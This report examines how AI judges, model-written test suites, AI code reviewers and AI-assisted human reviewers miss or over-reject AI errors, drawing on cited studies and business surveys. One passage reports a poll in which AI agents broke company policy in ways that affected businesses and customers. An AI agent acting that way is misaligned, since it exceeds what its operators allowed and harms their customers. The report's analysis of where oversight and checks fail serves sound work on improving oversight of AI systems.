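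The models could test their programs before submitting them, but these tests often missed the problem. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty programs. For eight of them, the model had tested only solutions that its mistaken condition happened to allow. For the other eight, the model had never run a test in which a complete valid solution passed. The first eight are another case of shared error, since the same misunderstanding shaped both the program and its test. The 16 were chosen to explain failures, so they don't show how common each cause is.

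People also write faulty checks, and a faulty deterministic check makes the same mistake every time. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and dropped 45 because the material supplied with them had defects. In 35 cases, the original code counted skipped tests as passes.

### Tests with wrong expected answers

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found the same over-rejection in test suites, a more common kind of check. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares each result with an expected answer. Four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, wrote suites for 164 programming problems from written descriptions. The suites caught 94% to 98% of wrong programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of correct ones.

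The usual fault was a wrong expected answer. Suppose a function should return the second-largest distinct number in a list. For the list 5, 5, 3, the answer is 3, but a model might write a test that expects 5, which every correct program would fail. In a separate evaluation, one model wrote 164 test suites, and 115 of them ran properly but rejected a program known to be correct because of mistakes like this.

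Chen and colleagues found that checking test suites against a single known-correct program can remove most of the bad ones. After they discarded every suite that rejected the program, the remaining Qwen suites rejected at most about 5% of other correct programs, compared with 58% to 81% before. But only 20% to 39% of the suites passed this check.

Chen and colleagues repaired the suites by running the known-correct program on each test input and replacing any wrong expected answer with the program's output. For one model, this raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%, and the repaired suites still caught about 95% of wrong programs. The model had chosen good inputs but was bad at working out the expected answers. But this repair requires a correct program, which is often what the developer is trying to obtain. Repaired suites also rejected correct programs more often when unrelated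 models had written them, probably because the tests still depended on incidental details of one solution.

Newer models without step-by-step reasoning had the same trouble. GPT-5.1's suites accepted 36% of correct programs, and Claude Opus 4.8's accepted 44%. On a subset of 80 problems, reasoning raised the acceptance rate for Claude Opus 4.8's suites from 49% to 79% but did not improve the rate for GPT-5.1's.

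### Why judges accept too much and written tests reject too much

Judges tend to be lenient because they can approve anything in which they notice no fault. But a program passes a test suite only if it passes every test, so a single wrong expected answer makes every correct program fail. If a suite has ten tests and each expected answer has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%.

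In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, 750 of them wrong, the weak judge released 562 wrong outputs and rejected 370 correct ones. A check with GPT-6 Astra's average rates from VerifierBench would release about 40 wrong outputs but reject about 3,000 correct ones. That might suit a payment system with staff to review rejections, but it would be a poor filter for a busy help desk.

An operator would probably notice on the first day if a check rejected everything. A developer who uses such checks to select training data for another model could more easily miss the problem, because rejected solutions are discarded. Trying each check on one solution known to be valid would expose any that reject everything. To find narrower faults, Yin and colleagues suggest also trying solutions that differ in ways the task allows, such as repairing a different file or leaving out an optional setting.

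## What happens in practice, with and without human reviewers

Companies already use one AI system to check another, and many also have a person approve the result. Surveys and company records cover work with real consequences, but usually nobody has checked every output to see which were wrong.

### What business surveys can show

In a survey of UK business leaders published in November 2026 by GWI, a market research company, 81% said AI was an everyday tool, and 56% said they had made a major decision based on an AI insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Leaders are using one AI system to check another's facts even though they know that AI makes mistakes, according to *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026).

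Nearly four in ten leaders reported having to redo work because of a bad decision, 36% reported delays, and 35% reported customer complaints. Woollacott writes that "More than half (26%)" reported financial losses, but those two figures contradict each other. The 26% figure is more likely to be right, because the article lists the consequences from most to least common and the next is reputational damage, at 24%.

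The 56% is a share of people, so it doesn't measure how often AI was wrong. Leaders who make more decisions with AI have more chances to make a bad one. If each decision had an independent 4% chance of relying on a wrong insight, a leader who made 20 of them would have a 56% chance of at least one bad decision. A leader who made only two would need about a 34% chance per decision to reach the same 56%.

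The survey also can't show that checking AI with AI caused the bad decisions. Some leaders may have been misled by an insight that no second system had checked. Even if leaders who cross-check reported more bad decisions than others, they might have started cross-checking because of those decisions, or they might use AI more. To measure the effect of the check, a researcher would have to compare similar decisions made with and without it.

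Other surveys confirm that errors get past companies' existing checks. Gaetano (2026) reports in *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* that 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company. This figure leaves out errors that no audit found, including all those at companies that never look for them.

AI agents can also do damage before anyone stops them. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (The News International, 2026) describes a Harris Poll of 685 chief information officers in eight countries. Overall, 31% had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, compared with 53% in the UK. If the countries had equal samples, the UK figure would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Dataiku, which commissioned the poll, sells AI software.

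The poll doesn't show whether a check came too late, missed the problem or didn't exist. To tell these apart, an investigator needs to know when the agent acted, when the action first had an effect, when the check returned its verdict and what evidence it had. A detailed incident report can supply this for one case, and a court ruling on invented citations can establish how a lawyer checked them. Neither can show how often such failures happen, because nobody writes a report or a ruling when a check works.

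### What accepted code-review comments measure

Software teams have better records, because their tools store every proposed change and every comment on it. A team that uses an AI code reviewer, as OpenAI does, can measure the share of the reviewer's comments that lead engineers to change the code. This acceptance rate is a rough estimate of how often the comments are right, but it is almost no help in estimating how many bugs the reviewer missed.

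Suppose that 75 of 1,000 proposed changes contain a bug, and that engineers accept a comment only when it identifies a real bug. The table compares two imaginary AI reviewers.

| | Cautious reviewer | Thorough reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Changes flagged | 20 | 100 |
| Real bugs found | 18 | 60 |
| False alarms | 2 | 40 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 60% |
| Bugs missed | 57 | 15 |
| Catch rate | 24% | 80% |

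A team that chose by acceptance rate would pick the cautious reviewer, which misses almost four times as many bugs as the thorough one. The thorough reviewer finds 42 more bugs but also raises 38 more false alarms. The extra false alarms are worth it if a missed bug could corrupt customers' data, but engineers who see too many of them may stop reading the reviewer's comments.

Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of correct flags. An engineer may ignore a real but minor bug, or make an unnecessary change because it is quicker than arguing. To estimate the catch rate, the team can closely review a random sample of the changes the AI approved, or trace bugs found later back to the changes that introduced them. The second method takes less work but finds only bugs that someone eventually notices.

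### How AI help changes a human reviewer's mistakes

Final review by a person, a common answer to doubts about AI checking, can prevent harm only if the operator holds the output back or can undo its effects. This is because people are usually slower than an AI judge. The reviewer also has to notice the error, and many reviewers now do their work with AI help.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied how such help affects people's judgments. They recruited 416 people online and collected 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items. Some tasks were to decide whether a robot's plan was safe or whether a model was lying, and others were questions of fact. Three people judged each item in each of three conditions, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer:

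- **No AI help.** People answered the question themselves.
- **Suggested answers.** Anthropic's Sonnet offered up to three answers with a short reason for each. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence, so that people wouldn't simply take its favourite.
- **Smaller questions.** Google's Gemini divided the task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the others to the person.

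Overall accuracy hardly changed. The groups were right on 62.5% of items without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's method. But Sonnet's suggestions had opposite effects depending on whether Sonnet had been right when answering alone.

| Items | Share of all items | Groups' accuracy without help | Groups' accuracy with Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet alone was right | 65.3% | About 76% | About 84% |
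| Sonnet alone was wrong | 34.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All items | 100% | 62.5% | 61.7% |

Accuracy was 7.3 points higher with suggestions on the two-thirds of items Sonnet got right, and 16.1 points lower on the third it got wrong. These differences nearly cancel out, so an operator who measured only overall accuracy would think the suggestions made little difference. Yet a human reviewer is most useful on the items the AI gets wrong. Gemini's method showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items Gemini alone got wrong.

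These figures only approximate catch rates, because a person could reject the AI's answer and then choose a different wrong one. The results on robot plans are closer to a catch rate. The groups correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions, and 84.9% with Gemini's method. Accuracy on safe plans rose with help, so the help may partly have made people more willing to call any plan safe.

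Seeing several suggested answers did not stop people from choosing the wrong one. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who chose one of the suggestions picked the right one only 11% of the time in the lie-detection test, and 16% in a test about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. They would have done better by choosing at random. Sonnet may have given more persuasive reasons for its top answer, or the question may have misled people in the same way it misled the model.

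Gemini's method was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but it often left them very little. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts and left none unanswered in 86.5% of sessions. People therefore spent most of their time reviewing Gemini's answers instead of supplying their own.

The study can't establish how much of the difference the AI help caused. Shi and colleagues recruited people for each condition separately, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. Only 11 people judged the robot plans without help, so a few unusually careful participants could have changed that group's results a lot. Each method also used a different model, so the results can't show whether the model or the method mattered more.

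The effects also varied widely between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a test of when it is right to treat groups of people differently, but Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a test that required finding facts. Sonnet could search the web when it produced the answers used for comparison but not when it made those suggestions, so a better-informed assistant might have done less harm.

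The overall accuracy figures don't describe ordinary office work, because the researchers chose tasks that a model found hard and the participants were paid online workers instead of specialists in each subject. A trained refund clerk might be better at resisting a wrong suggestion about the shop's policy.

### When to rely on a person

People can still contribute something that a second model can't. In the same study, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini. Without help, the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore have been right on 78.0% of items, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

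Shi and colleagues tried to get closer to that figure by letting software choose between the human and AI answers. One rule adjusted the confidence scores to match past accuracy, then took the answer with the higher score. Another used the human answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. They tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure, adjustment and type of AI help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than that of the better source alone.

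The software did poorly because confidence is a weak guide to whether an answer is right. Sonnet's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, and Gemini's with an AUROC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. For people, the researchers used agreement within each group of three, which had an AUROC of 0.64.

This is a problem for an operator who sends only the AI's uncertain cases to a person. If the shop's assistant confidently counts the refund window from the wrong date, the person never sees the case. Reviewing a random sample of confident cases would catch some of these mistakes, but most of the others would still go through.

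Giving reviewers the evidence without the AI's conclusion may help. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but no verdict. They also suggest asking people for their own judgment before showing them any advice, though they did not test this. For example, a refund reviewer could use the purchase date, the request date and the policy to reach a decision before seeing the assistant's. This would take longer, and in the study, spending much more time on an item did not consistently make people more accurate.

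### Why an explanation may not expose an error

Reviewers often rely on the model's explanation of its answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses "error verifiability" to mean how well such explanations help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

To measure it, they first show a rater a question and an answer, and ask whether the answer is right. They then have a rater judge the same answer with the explanation included. This sorts the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the first judgment was correct. The score is the average of the four groups' accuracy with the explanation:

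v = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) / 4,

where a₁ to a₄ are the shares of each group that the rater judges correctly. As with balanced accuracy, a rater who accepts everything scores 0.5.

In a small test, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems. Their judgments were correct 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. Each student judged eight answers of each kind, so each percentage is based on 152 judgments and the difference could easily be due to chance. There is no sign that explanations helped these students, who could often work out the answer themselves.

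Zhu and colleagues used three small AI models as raters for the main experiments because collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive. In the settings the researchers chose, the AI raters agreed moderately with the students (κ of about 0.5). On the students' problems, explanations raised the AI raters' accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8% when they answered without reasoning first, but the raters scored 85.0% without any explanation when they could reason first. The explanations seem to have helped mainly by replacing reasoning that the raters could have done themselves.

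Training a model to give better answers did not reliably make its mistakes easier to spot. The researchers followed two small open models through several stages of training. One of them, Tulu 3.1 8B, improved by 56 percentage points on school mathematics problems, but its error verifiability changed little.

Tulu's explanations became less useful after a stage that trains the model to write answers people prefer. Of the wrong answers that raters had accepted without an explanation, seeing the explanation led them to catch 71.7% before that stage and 60.2% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes all of a model's answers more fluent, including the wrong ones.

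The study also compared seven models, from small open ones to Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The most accurate models tended to have the lowest error verifiability, mainly because raters missed more of their mistakes. This doesn't prove that stronger models write more misleading explanations, because these models fail on fewer and harder questions, where errors are probably difficult to spot regardless of the explanation. Sorting answers by whether a rater could judge them unaided removes only part of this difference in difficulty.

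An operator who upgrades the generator shouldn't assume that human reviewers will catch the same share of its errors. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem with AI judges.

Adding new information to the explanations helped, but changing their style or having them express a suitable degree of doubt did not. For mathematics, the researchers compared several of the model's own solutions and rewrote the explanation to show where the solutions differed. For factual questions, they added the results of an outside fact-check. Similarly, a refund reviewer would benefit more from seeing the order record than from a longer explanation by the assistant.

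### Rare errors and misplaced trust

Better AI can also make a human reviewer's job harder. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that errors become rarer as AI becomes more accurate, and that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare problems. If one refund in 1,000 is wrong and each review takes a minute, a reviewer encounters a wrong refund once every 17 hours or so, on average. The paper also cites an analysis showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate.

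Total errors can rise even when accuracy improves, if the volume of work grows enough. In a hypothetical example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications to a government agency, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. Harmful approvals then rise by half, because 3 × ½ = 1.5. The example assumes that the new applications are as likely to be harmful as the old ones.

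A reviewer who notices errors may still keep trusting the system that made them. In experiments described in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), some participants received no feedback on whether an assistant's claims were true. False claims persuaded them less easily than true ones did. But by the final trial, those whose assistant had made false claims trusted it as much as those with a helpful assistant trusted theirs. Perhaps the people given false claims were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

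The people who make the final decision may also be the most inclined to trust AI. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports on a survey in which Charter questioned 5,002 AI-using workers. Of those in management or executive roles, one in three trusted AI over their own judgment, while only 16.3% of other employees did. The survey did not test whose judgment was better, and that trust may sometimes be justified, for example when a manager uses AI for work outside their expertise.

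An operator could address both problems by adding known errors to the reviewer's cases and then pointing out any the reviewer missed. Errors would be less rare, and the reviewer would get feedback that ordinary work seldom provides. The operator could also use the results to estimate what share of errors the reviewer catches, if the added errors resembled the ones the AI makes.
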